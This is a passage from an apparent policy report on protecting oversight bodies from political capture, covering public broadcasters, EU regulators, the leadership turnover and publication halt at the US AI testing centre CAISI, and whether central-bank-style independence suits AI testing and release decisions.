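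The evidence about STVR's news is mixed. State Media Monitor's *Slovak Television and Radio (STVR)* (2025), a profile updated in October 2026, cites a study of four broadcasters' evening news in February 2026. STVR was the only one with more positive than negative coverage of the government, by 9.8 to 6.2 per cent. But a private channel gave the governing parties an even larger share of its political coverage than STVR did, and a study that STVR commissioned found no balance problems in 93.9 per cent of items. Slovakia's Constitutional Court has asked the EU Court of Justice whether the 2024 law is compatible with the European Media Freedom Act.

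In Poland, two opposing governments took over the same public broadcasters eight years apart. In December 2015, the conservative Law and Justice party passed a law that immediately ended the terms of the broadcasters' managers and let the treasury minister choose new ones. He put a former Law and Justice politician in charge of the television company, TVP. The next summer, parliament gave the power to appoint managers to a new National Media Council, on which the party had a majority. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the constitution required a role for the older National Broadcasting Council, but the National Media Council continued to make the appointments.

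Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023 but could not repeal these laws, because the president, an ally of Law and Justice, could veto a repeal. The culture minister instead used the state's rights as the companies' sole shareholder to dismiss their managers. When the president vetoed money for the broadcasters, the minister put the companies into liquidation, and his liquidators kept them on the air. Tusk's supporters argued that TVP had become a propaganda outlet and that the National Media Council was unconstitutional. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, which had criticised TVP under the previous government, had serious doubts about the legality of the takeover. Both governments bypassed existing appointments by means that appeared lawful, and future governments could copy the second method without a vote in parliament.

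### How often governments take powers back

*National De-delegation in Multi-Level Settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) looked for every attempt to take powers back from telecoms and electricity regulators in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 2000 and 2020. Governments tried often, usually because electricity prices had risen or a regulator's decisions threatened a favoured national company. But no government abolished a regulator outright, and the study lists 14 attempts that did not last. Governments later reversed seven, abandoned three before they took effect and made four temporary. The regulators also gained many new powers.

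Rangoni and Thatcher give most of the credit to European law. A simple majority is usually enough to change a regulator's statute, but the European Commission can take the government to court. The Spanish energy regulator regained its power to set network tariffs this way in 2019, after a four-year case. The findings are therefore less reassuring for countries outside the EU, although Britain seldom took powers back from regulators even without such pressure.

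The study counts changes to powers and formal controls, so it is a poor guide to who runs the regulators. In 2013 Spain merged several regulators into one, following a plan that the telecoms company Telefónica had commissioned. No regulator formally disappeared, but the merger ended the terms of the telecoms regulator's head and a board member, both appointed by the previous government.

### Countermeasures and their costs

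*Automatic succession* by a deputy denies the government a choice of acting head, but only if the law rules out every alternative. When the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau resigned in November 2017, his deputy was supposed to take over under the bureau's statute. The director had promoted an aide to deputy that same day. Trump appointed his budget director as acting head instead, and a judge refused to block the appointment because the general law on vacancies also applied. Automatic succession can also let a departing head choose a successor. Giving the deputy a fixed term and a separate appointment procedure would prevent this.

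Limits on acting service work only if something happens when the time runs out. If the post is just left empty, the limit helps a president who wants the body to do nothing. POGO's *Abuses of the Vacancies Act* calls on Congress to close the law's loopholes. The most useful change would be to stop a new nomination from extending an acting head's time in the post.

Under a *holdover* rule, members stay in office until their successors arrive. This prevents gaps, but it favors whichever side prefers the old members, as it did at Hungary's Media Council in 2019. Members can also still choose to leave. Bednar and Phillips note in *Quorum Rules in the Face of Presidential Removal* that the member who retired from the Merit Systems Protection Board could have served for another year.

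To stop a government from removing an oversight body's leaders by abolishing the body, a law can require any successor body to keep them until their terms end. The EU Court of Justice came close to this rule in 2014. Hungary had replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority and ended his six-year term early, and the court held that a reorganisation did not justify cutting the term short. Such a rule would also keep a failed body's leaders in office after a genuine reform, so the law needs an exception for proven misconduct or incapacity.

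A founding law that is hard to amend protects against extra seats, abolition and changes to the appointment rules. But it also makes mistakes in the law hard to correct and, as in Hungary, can lock in one party's appointees. The law must protect the body's powers as well as its existence. Poland's constitution guaranteed the National Broadcasting Council's existence, but parliament could still transfer the council's power to make its most important appointments to someone else.

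### A deadline in a deadlocked parliament

The remaining countermeasure is a deadline, after which another institution fills the seat. Suppose the invented 300-seat parliament must fill a vacancy on an AI oversight board by a two-thirds majority, and the government is again 35 votes short. Each side values its own ally at 10, a neutral expert at 6 and the other side's ally at 0. The opposition values an empty seat at 1, but the government values it at 7, because the board is about to publish an awkward report and would lack a quorum with the seat empty. The government therefore prefers the vacancy to a compromise on a neutral expert.

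| What happens after 90 days | Value to government | Value to opposition | Who gains by refusing to compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seat stays empty | 7 | 1 | Government |
| The minister appoints an ally | 10 | 0 | Government |
| The old member, an opposition ally, stays | 0 | 10 | Opposition |
| A panel of judges picks a neutral expert | 6 | 6 | Nobody |
| A panel picks a government ally half the time and a neutral expert otherwise | 8 | 3 | Government |

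The deadline ends the deadlock in every row except the first, but it reliably produces a neutral member only if the panel is neutral. Even a moderate bias gives one side a reason to wait, since an equal chance of 10 or 6 is worth 8 on average. The law therefore has to protect the panel's own appointments from the government. Drawing lots among candidates whom both sides accept as qualified would be harder to manipulate, but either side could reject every candidate, so the panel would still have to draw up the list.

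In the United States, Congress can let courts appoint only lower-ranking officials, because the Constitution requires the president to nominate the most senior ones and the Senate to approve them. For example, judges can fill a vacancy for US attorney, a federal prosecutor, once an interim appointment has lasted 120 days. In July 2025 the federal judges in New Jersey used this power to replace Alina Habba, formerly Trump's personal lawyer, with her deputy. The Justice Department dismissed the deputy the same day and reinstalled Habba as acting US attorney by another route. She resigned in December, after an appeals court ruled that she was serving unlawfully.

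## How AI institutes and regulators choose their leaders

Governments have written almost no rules about who runs the institutes that test advanced AI. The American, British, European, Japanese and South Korean institutes each belong to a larger public body, which can usually replace the head without asking anyone outside government. In the table, "no rule" means no law or founding document has a rule for that particular post, although general employment law may still apply.

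| | US: CAISI | UK: AI Security Institute | EU: AI Office | Japan: AI Safety Institute | South Korea: AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department | The science and technology department | The European Commission | A public agency under the economy ministry | A state research institute |
| Who chooses the head | The Commerce Department | The department, under civil service rules | The Commission | The host agency, whose president the economy minister appoints | The host institute, under the science ministry |
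| Confirmation | None | None | None | None | None |
| Eligibility | No rule | Merit, normally after open competition | General rules for senior EU officials | No rule | No rule |
| Term | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Dismissal | No special protection | Ordinary civil service and employment law | The Commission may retire senior officials "in the interests of the service" | No special protection | No special protection |
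| Vacancy | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

The AI Office has the most power of the five. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the office supervises them. Yet under the EU's AI Act the office is a function of the Commission, not a separate body. Its first director, Lucilla Sioli, already ran AI policy in the same department. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which gives the office some protection from national politicians but not from the Commission's own industrial policy.

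Japan's economy ministry promotes the AI industry and also supervises the agency that hosts the country's AI institute. The same ministry housed Japan's main nuclear regulator before the Fukushima accident, a conflict of interest that Japan has since removed. The conflict is milder for AI because the institute cannot license or forbid anything. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister operate a safety institute but doesn't set a term for its head or restrict when the head can be dismissed.

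### CAISI's directors

The American institute opened in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic adviser in the Biden White House. She left in February 2025, a few weeks after Donald Trump took office. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to The Daily Signal. When NIST, the centre's parent agency, briefed its advisory committee on the reform, seven of the eight people it listed under leadership, including the director, had acting titles (NIST, 2025).

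In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI and then dropped him. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says he held the job for four days. The Daily Signal reported that the Commerce Department itself picked Chris Fall while Burns was still in onboarding, and that an official thanked Burns without giving a reason for the change. The outlet had first reported that Burns would leave CAISI, but later corrected this.

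The accounts therefore differ on who made the decision and when. If the Post is right, the White House overruled the department that had the power to appoint. The timing would matter if the law protected CAISI's director from dismissal, because such protection normally begins when someone takes office. A government could avoid it by withdrawing the appointment during onboarding.

Because the centre tests Anthropic's models, there is a reasonable argument for keeping a former Anthropic researcher out of the job. But the centre also tests models from OpenAI, where Burns had worked too, and none of these accounts mentions that as an objection. A genuine conflict-of-interest rule would have treated both employers alike.

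Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The department's April statement called him the "next Director" and did not say the job was temporary, but an official described it that way when Fall resigned on 20 July. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, doubted that Fall had left by choice. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) cited public reports that the White House had ousted both men and asked for the reasons.

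Arvind Raman, CAISI's acting director since July, was dean of engineering at Purdue University before the Senate confirmed him as head of NIST on 18 May, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). CAISI's director doesn't need Senate confirmation, so the Federal Vacancies Reform Act and its 210-day limit on acting heads do not apply, and Raman can hold both posts for as long as the government likes. In July the department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. Nearly sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, ABC News reported that the centre still didn't have one. The centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its functions under the new name it received in the autumn but does not name a director.

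The White House has been taking over much of the director's role. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that in about April Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage CAISI. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. If the move goes ahead, even a strict procedure for appointing the director would protect less than it seems to, because some of the most important staff would report to someone else.

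### The halt to publication

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, names Cairncross as one of those officials. It links the instruction to growing concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The executive order directed the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop classified tests of cyber capability. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

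Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter dated 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted the security concerns but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied in Lutnick, whose department houses the centre, so he evidently thought the decision lay with the White House.

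The halt was only partial, so ABC News' statement that the centre has stopped publishing its research is too broad. On 17 July the government released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), nine days after CAISI finished testing the Chinese model. Later that month CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The centre still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments on one draft until February 2027.

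Both of these assessments cover models that anyone can download. A security official could defend publishing them because attackers can already study such models themselves, whereas a report on an unreleased American model might give them new information. But a government that wanted to embarrass Chinese companies and spare American ones might publish the same two reports. Khanna complained about a different omission. CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models reportedly left out results on propaganda and censorship, although the administration had instructed the centre in its AI Action Plan to study these and publish its findings where appropriate. Neither motive explains this omission well, because the results would have embarrassed China without helping attackers.

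Fall was the director when the order came. He had no fixed term or protection against dismissal, so he could have lost his job for insisting on publication. Neither Axios nor MeriTalk connects the order with his resignation six weeks later.

### CAISI's turnover rate

Hanretty and Koop's turnover rate, one divided by average tenure in years, depends heavily on whom one counts as a head of the centre.

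| Heads counted | Average tenure | Turnover rate |
|---|---|---|
| Burns (4 days) and Fall (about 88 days) | 46 days | 7.9 |
| Fall only | 88 days | 4.1 |
| Kelly (about a year), Burns and Fall | 152 days | 2.4 |

The European regulators in their study averaged 0.19, so CAISI looks very unstable on any of these counts. But the figures are based on at most three people, and they leave out the fourteen months between Kelly's departure and Burns's selection. If the next head stayed five years, the rate across all four heads would fall from 2.4 to about 0.6.

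The vulnerability rate is even less informative. The institute has been through only one change of government, in January 2025, so its rate can only be 0 or 1. Kelly left within a month, but the institute got a new head within six months only if an interim leader counts.

### The bill before Congress

The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 to advance a bill that would put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the commerce secretary, acting through the under secretary who runs NIST, to appoint a director with suitable experience and qualifications within three months. It does not set a term, require confirmation, limit dismissal or specify who takes over when the post is empty.

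The bill adds little protection, as measured by Gilardi's six questions about a regulator's head. It would score 0.33 for dismissal, because it has no specific rule, and 0 on the other five questions. That averages about 0.06, compared with 0.70 for the invented regulator's head. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that putting the centre into law would help insulate it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The bill would make abolition harder, at least until its provisions expire after five years, but it wouldn't have kept Burns in his job or shortened Raman's time as acting director.

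The draft is a little better on publication. It would let the director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate", which formally takes the decision away from the White House, but a director whom the secretary can dismiss will probably ask first. The centre would also need companies' consent to publish information they had supplied. That makes sense for trade secrets, but a company could also withhold consent to hide an embarrassing result if the evidence came from its own files. A duty to publish a summary of every evaluation, with narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets, would reduce the director's discretion and make it harder for ministers to influence what is published.

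The draft would also deny the director any power to regulate or enforce. The centre would then resemble the investigative bodies whose protections against dismissal are most likely to survive *Slaughter*. The committee could have tried to protect the director on that basis, but it mostly debated resources. The draft authorises $20 million a year, twice the 2026 appropriation. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

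### National regulators under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires national regulators to be more independent than the Commission's own AI Office. Article 70 requires each member state to have at least one authority that supervises AI products on the market and at least one that oversees the organisations certifying them. These authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" and must have enough money and qualified staff. The article does not specify who appoints their leaders, how long those leaders serve, or when a government may dismiss them.

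EU law is much more precise about data protection authorities, which must be completely independent. Each country must appoint their members to terms of at least four years through a transparent procedure, and may dismiss them only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. The AI Act requires this stronger protection only for the authorities that supervise certain high-risk uses, mainly in policing, border control and the courts. For most other AI systems, a country can choose a supervisor that its government controls.

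In September 2025, an Italian law made the National Cybersecurity Agency the main market supervisor for AI and put the Agency for Digital Italy in charge of overseeing certifiers. The prime minister appoints the cybersecurity agency's head for up to four years, renewable for up to four more, and can dismiss them. The prime minister must inform parliamentary committees before making the appointment but does not need their consent. Italy's data protection authority had proposed itself for the AI role, citing its independence. The government's choice has practical advantages, since the cybersecurity agency already employs technical experts, but the agency's leadership has proved sensitive to politics. Its first head, the computer scientist Roberto Baldoni, resigned in March 2023, less than five months after Giorgia Meloni's government took office, and a career official replaced him. A departure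 so soon after a change of government counts against the agency on Hanretty and Koop's measure.

Spain created a new agency, AESIA, before the AI Act became law. Under the agency's 2023 statute, its president is the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, a political appointee in the ministry, although the law that authorised the agency promised it full independence from the public administration. The president also chairs the governing council, which appoints and removes the director on the president's proposal. Regulators score lower on Gilardi's index if their heads may hold another government office, as AESIA's president must.

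A specialised agency has advantages over Italy's arrangement, because supervising AI is its main job and it doesn't have to weigh that job against protecting government networks. Yet Spain's design is probably riskier in individual cases, because a political appointee chairs the council and can follow its business from the inside. An Italian prime minister who wanted to influence a case would have to put pressure on the agency from outside. The Commission can challenge either arrangement only under a general phrase in Article 70, whereas Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act at least lists the grounds for dismissing a broadcaster's head.

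### The UN's scientific panel

No single government chooses the members of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 to assess research on AI's risks and benefits. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated. UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them. The Assembly appointed those 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

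Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, which prevents any government or company from filling the panel with its own people. This limit of 5 per cent of the panel is far stricter than Germany's one-third cap on state-linked members of broadcasting councils. The country with the most powerful AI companies could not block the appointments in the vote.

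The Secretary-General has the greatest influence, because the Assembly votes only on the names he recommends. Governments can influence who holds that office, since any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a candidate. Guterres leaves at the end of 2026, so his successor will recommend the next panel. All 40 terms began together instead of being staggered, so a single new list could replace every member in 2029.

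The panel's distance from governments also limits its work. The panel relies mainly on existing research and has no power to make a company hand over an unreleased model for testing.

### The case for ministerial control

Ministers have a reasonable case for keeping control of the institutes, most of which test and advise but can't fine a company or block a model. An institute without legal powers needs powerful people to listen to it, access to classified information, and a minister who will fight for its budget. Ministers may also legitimately set its priorities. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Because the government announced the change publicly, voters could judge it.

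The British institute is also the best evidence that closeness to government can work. It has no more statutory protection than CAISI, but Transformer reports that it has more influence across government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. When OpenAI and Anthropic documented the risks of recent models, they listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none that CAISI had found.

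Money may explain much of the difference, since the British institute can afford many more tests. Transformer puts the institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while ABC News puts it at about eight times. The estimates differ mostly because Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million government loan to CAISI's $10 million appropriation.

CAISI's experience can be used to argue for or against moving it closer to the White House. It appears to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the government's export controls forced the model offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Yet the test results seem to have had little influence on a decision that people close to the president were fighting over. Those who favour the move expect it to bring CAISI prominence and perhaps funding. But a cabinet secretary already controlled the centre, and this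 did not give it a say in the decision. The British institute's influence may owe more to prime ministers' interest in its work than to their power to replace its head.

The case for control also weakens as test results start to have consequences, because a company that needs a favourable result has a reason to lobby whoever can replace the tester. CAISI has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, and the AI Office's findings can lead to fines.

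Ministers can also get an institute's advice without having the power to dismiss its head at will. The House bill would guarantee CAISI's director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. A director with a fixed term could use both rights just as well, with less to fear from reporting an unwelcome result.

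## Whether the case for independent central banks applies to AI

A fixed term for CAISI's director would copy a protection that central bankers already have. Expertise alone does not explain why they have it, since a finance minister can take experts' advice and still make the decision. The main reason is that governments find it hard to keep promises about inflation. In full, the argument runs:

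1. A government can gain in the short run by breaking a promise that serves the public in the long run.
2. The legislature can write the goal down.
3. Outsiders can observe whether the body achieves it.
4. The choices involved do not mainly decide who wins and who loses.
5. The legislature should therefore delegate those choices to leaders whom the government cannot easily replace.

AI oversight involves two tasks. *Measuring* means finding out what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a company's network. *Deciding* means ruling on whether the developer may release it. The case for independent central banks is a good argument for protecting the people who measure from political capture, but a much weaker one for protecting the people who decide.

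### Why governments break promises about inflation

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The policy that looks best in advance stops looking best once people have acted on it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described it in 1977.

Suppose a government promises 2 per cent inflation, and employers and unions agree wages on that basis. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and employers hire more people for a while. Suppose also that each percentage point of unexpected inflation gives the public 4 units of benefit through extra jobs, and that inflation does harm, in the same units, equal to the square of its distance from 2 per cent.

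| People expect | Government delivers | Gain from jobs | Harm from inflation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 4% | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4% | 4% | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 4% | 2% | −8 | 0 | −8 |

Whatever people expect, the government does best by delivering 4 per cent inflation. Employers and unions can work this out, so they expect 4 per cent, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. The government in this example is acting in the public's interest, because its score measures public welfare. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) makes the same point about Kydland and Prescott's result. Everyone would be better off with a central banker who cares only about hitting 2 per cent and whom the government cannot dismiss for it.

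Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, complains in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020) that economists tend to assume officials will care so much about the target without explaining why. His own explanation is professional esteem. He builds on *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2004), which models politicians as working for re-election and officials as working for their reputation.

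In that model, a policy's result is the sum of the policymaker's effort and ability, and nobody else can tell the two apart. An extra unit of effort makes an official look one unit more able, and it raises a politician's chance of re-election by about 0.4/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of ability among politicians. If σ is 0.2, the politician's incentive is 2, which is stronger than the official's incentive of 1. If σ is 1, the politician's incentive is only 0.4, because differences in talent then affect results much more than a little extra effort does. The units are arbitrary, but the direction is useful. Tasks that depend more on talent than on effort suit officials, and testing advanced AI is surely one of them.

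Central bankers can seek the esteem of academic economists and of each other. But most of the people able to judge an AI tester's work are employed by the companies whose models the institute tests, so a tester who wants their respect has a reason to be lenient with those companies.

### Testing the premises on AI

Governments are tempted to break their promises on both monetary policy and AI. A government might promise to block any model above a certain level of risk, so that companies spend more on safety during development. But once a leading company has finished a model that exceeds that level, the government is tempted to allow its release, which would bring growth and prestige now, while the harm is uncertain and would come later. In *Central bank independence* (2026), Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, describes a similar temptation in bank regulation. He says that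 lobbying against the rules grows as the last crisis recedes.

Governments can also break promises by becoming stricter. In *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, Jamison (2026) argues that independent regulators matter because governments are tempted to change the rules after companies have made large, irreversible investments. An AI developer that has just paid for a data centre is in this position.

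A body that measures the safety of AI models promises to publish the results whatever they are. Suppose three models in ten fail a safety test, and everyone knows that the minister would have each failure reported as a pass. A hospital that reads that a model passed still faces a 30 per cent chance that it is unsafe, the same as if nobody had tested it, so even the honest passes are useless to the hospital.

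This temptation cannot justify independence by itself. Tucker points out in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that every part of government has trouble with commitment, so the same argument could justify delegating almost anything. The case for independence therefore depends mostly on the other premises.

*Writing the goal down* is possible when the job is measuring what models can do. A statute can tell an institute to test every model above a certain size for listed abilities, by a published method, before release. When the job is deciding whether models can be released, the obvious goal is to block those that pose an unacceptable risk, but this leaves the regulator to choose what is acceptable. Tucker writes that "committing to something vague or indeterminate is hardly commitment at all". He contrasts a rule that banks must hold capital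 worth a stated percentage of their assets with a standard that they must act prudently. An AI equivalent of the rule would forbid releasing a model that raised a novice's chance of completing a specified attack by more than a stated amount, but no legislature has agreed on that amount.

*Observing success* is easiest for central banks, because statisticians publish inflation every month. It is very hard for release decisions, where success, as Bailey says of financial stability, "comes when nothing happens". Suppose a careless regulator approves 20 models, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. It has a 67 per cent chance (0.98 to the power of 20) of a clean record. A careful regulator that approves 20 models with a 0.1 per cent chance each has a 98 per cent chance of a clean record. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of care, since it is only about one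 and a half times as likely under the careful regulator.

Measuring is somewhere in between. A test that finds no dangerous ability may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough, but another institute can repeat it, and users who discover the ability after release will expose the mistake. These checks disappear if the model or the result stays secret. In the slides for a lecture on his book *Unelected Power* (2018), Tucker criticises bank supervision for this reason, calling it a "trust us" regime. Supervisors refused to publish the condition of individual banks, so legislators could judge their work only after a bank had failed.

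The case for protecting release decisions is weakest on *winners and losers*. Holding back one company's model helps its rivals. Allowing a model that anyone can download helps small businesses and researchers, at some risk to people who never use it. Interest rates also create losers, but they apply to the whole economy. Bailey finds that the challenge to independence is strongest when a regulator tells individual firms what to do, and a release decision always concerns an individual firm. A test result can also cost a company money, but the tester doesn't choose between the company and its rivals. However, the choice of what to test can favour companies that are good at avoiding one kind of harm and bad at avoiding another, so legislators should decide openly what is tested.

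Agreed risk thresholds would do more than anything else to change whether the case for independence applies to the regulator's decisions. If the legislature set the threshold, it would also settle most of the conflict between safety and access, and the regulator would only have to apply the threshold. Better measurement would help outsiders check the result. For example, data on near misses and on attacks that a model made easier would expose a careless regulator long before a disaster. But a firm threshold also gives people more reason to manipulate each measurement. If a score of 49 permits release and 51 forbids it, anyone who wants the model released will put pressure on the testers, who would then need stronger protection than they do now.

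### The democratic objection

Voters can throw out a bad government without losing faith in democracy, but they cannot throw out the head of an independent agency. Tucker worries that failures by such people gradually erode trust in the whole system. He thinks unelected officials already hold too much power, and his book sets seven conditions for giving them any more, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints. An independent agency is justified only after wide public debate and only if:

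- the legislature can specify the goal;
- the public's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost;
- the government has a problem committing to a settled policy;
- the agency's tools should work, and experts outside it can judge them;
- the agency won't make big choices about distribution or values, or shift political power;
- the legislature is able to oversee the agency and the law behind it;
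- society can give officials enough esteem to keep them to the goal.

Decisions on releasing AI models fail several of these conditions. Tucker contrasts financial stability, where hardly anyone wants more crises, with environmental policy, where people disagree about the goal itself. Hardly anyone wants a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, but people disagree about how much risk and job loss to accept in return for better medicine. Blocking a release may not work if a foreign company publishes a similar model a few months later. And if advanced AI is as powerful as its developers expect, deciding who may use it would shift political power far more than setting interest rates does. On this view, the importance of AI is a reason to leave these decisions to people whom voters can remove.

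Alesina and Tabellini also favour leaving decisions to politicians where the public's preferences are likely to change, citing the change in American views on foreign policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A single serious incident could change opinion on AI as quickly, and a regulator with a fixed mandate would be slow to respond.

Supporters of presidential control make the same objection in constitutional terms. President Trump's order extending White House review to independent agencies, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), states that powerful officials must be "supervised and controlled by the people's elected President". In *Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If a protected commission approved a model that then caused a disaster,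 the president could blame the commission, and voters could not punish anyone.

Even the case for central bank independence has critics. The economist Larry Summers told Tucker in 2017 that independence might no longer be justifiable in its current form, partly because the main problem had become too little inflation. The inflation of the early 2020s weakened that argument, but Summers's other point, that monetary policy had moved closer to ordinary politics, is still fair. Morris (2025), in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, objects that unelected central bankers decide big distributional trade-offs.

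The objection is much weaker against a body that only tests AI systems. Instead of delegating power on grounds of expertise, Tucker proposes a body of experts that publishes advice and leaves the decision to politicians. An AI testing institute can be such a body. Its leaders still need protection against dismissal, because a minister who can dismiss them at will can also get them to change their advice before it is published.

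### What the replies can achieve

Bailey (2026), in *The institutional form of independent central banks*, replies that these institutions are not independent of democracy, because Parliament sets their objectives and can change them. A narrow mandate answers much of the objection, but only where the legislature can write one. For AI release decisions, such a mandate would need an agreed threshold, which does not yet exist.

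When an oversight body publishes the reasons for its decisions, legislators and outside experts can check whether it treated two companies alike, and it is harder for a minister to intervene unnoticed. Publishing reasons is less useful when the important ones involve trade secrets.

An override lets elected politicians reverse a decision without dismissing the person who made it. Tucker would require the statute to define any such power and the government to disclose any use of it to the legislature and the public. Canada's Parliament did roughly this when it restarted the Chalk River reactor by emergency law. In Australia, the government can overrule the central bank on interest rates but must explain itself to parliament. A recent attempt to abolish this power failed.

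An override need not destroy the commitment if using it is embarrassing. In the inflation example, the government gains 4 points by breaking its promise, so it will keep the promise if the support it would lose by overriding openly outweighs those 4 points. AI is different because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a central bank can reverse a bad interest rate at its next meeting. It would therefore make sense to let a government block a model quickly, but to require a delay and a vote in the legislature before it overrules a refusal to approve one.

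### Secrets and national security

Central banks rarely need secret intelligence to set interest rates, but a decision on releasing an AI model may depend on whether foreign spies have already stolen it, whether a rival state has something similar, or whether the armed forces are relying on a weakness the model would reveal. An independent commission might not have this information and could not act on all of it. Alesina and Tabellini would leave foreign policy to politicians because nobody can fix its goals precisely in advance, and that reasoning applies to release decisions that turn on national security.

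The executive doesn't need to control the measurements, because testers can hold security clearances and whether a model can write working attack code doesn't depend on who is president. But a minister might classify a result because it is embarrassing. Tucker's rules for emergencies suggest a safeguard, since they forbid suspending an agency's independence without a formal legal step that the legislature and the public can see. A minister who wanted to withhold a test result could be required to sign an order that expires after a fixed period, and a legislative committee could receive the full result in closed session.

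US law already favors this approach, because after *Slaughter* the leaders of a body that only tests and reports are more likely to keep their protection against dismissal than the leaders of a body that can block models.

### Nuclear regulators and broadcasters as alternative models

| | Central bank setting interest rates | Nuclear regulator | Public broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it produces | One rate for the whole economy | Permission for a particular reactor | Information, some of it about the government |
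| Goal | Often a number | Safety, with some numerical benchmarks | Broad duties such as impartiality |
| How errors come to light | Inflation figures | Inspections, near misses and, rarely, accidents | Rival media and audiences |
| Closest AI task | Running a fixed test and reporting the score | Deciding on release | Choosing what to test and publish |

Nuclear safety is the best model for release decisions. A nuclear regulator rules on one company's product, can refuse permission, and faces a government that wants the benefits on schedule. Nuclear safety also provides an example of an agreed threshold, the American regulator's benchmark of one case of serious damage to a reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate that risk because they know how pumps and valves fail and have decades of operating records. Nobody can yet estimate an AI model's risk in the same way.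 A regulator can also shut down a reactor that turns out to be unsafe, but can't do this with a model already in public hands. Both differences are reasons for more caution before release, but neither settles who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

Broadcasting is a useful comparison for AI measurement, even though it is less technical. Like a newsroom, an AI institute produces information that may embarrass the government, and the government can distort that information just by leaving things out. CAISI's reported omission of results on Chinese propaganda would be an example if the reason was political. The central bank model is of little help in deciding which dangers deserve attention, because no numerical target can settle that choice. A board whose members come from several institutions, with no government majority, offers better protection, provided that the government cannot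 veto the other institutions' nominees, as Hungary's can.

The comparisons also suggest that success at one task should count only so far towards giving a body another. Conti-Brown warns of "independence accretion", in which people expect more from a body's independence than its design can support. An institute trusted for testing models well would be an obvious candidate to decide on their release, but that trust would not give it a mandate to choose how much risk the public should bear. If one body must do both jobs, Tucker's rules would require a separate committee for each job, with most members sitting on only one.

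## Designs for a new AI oversight body

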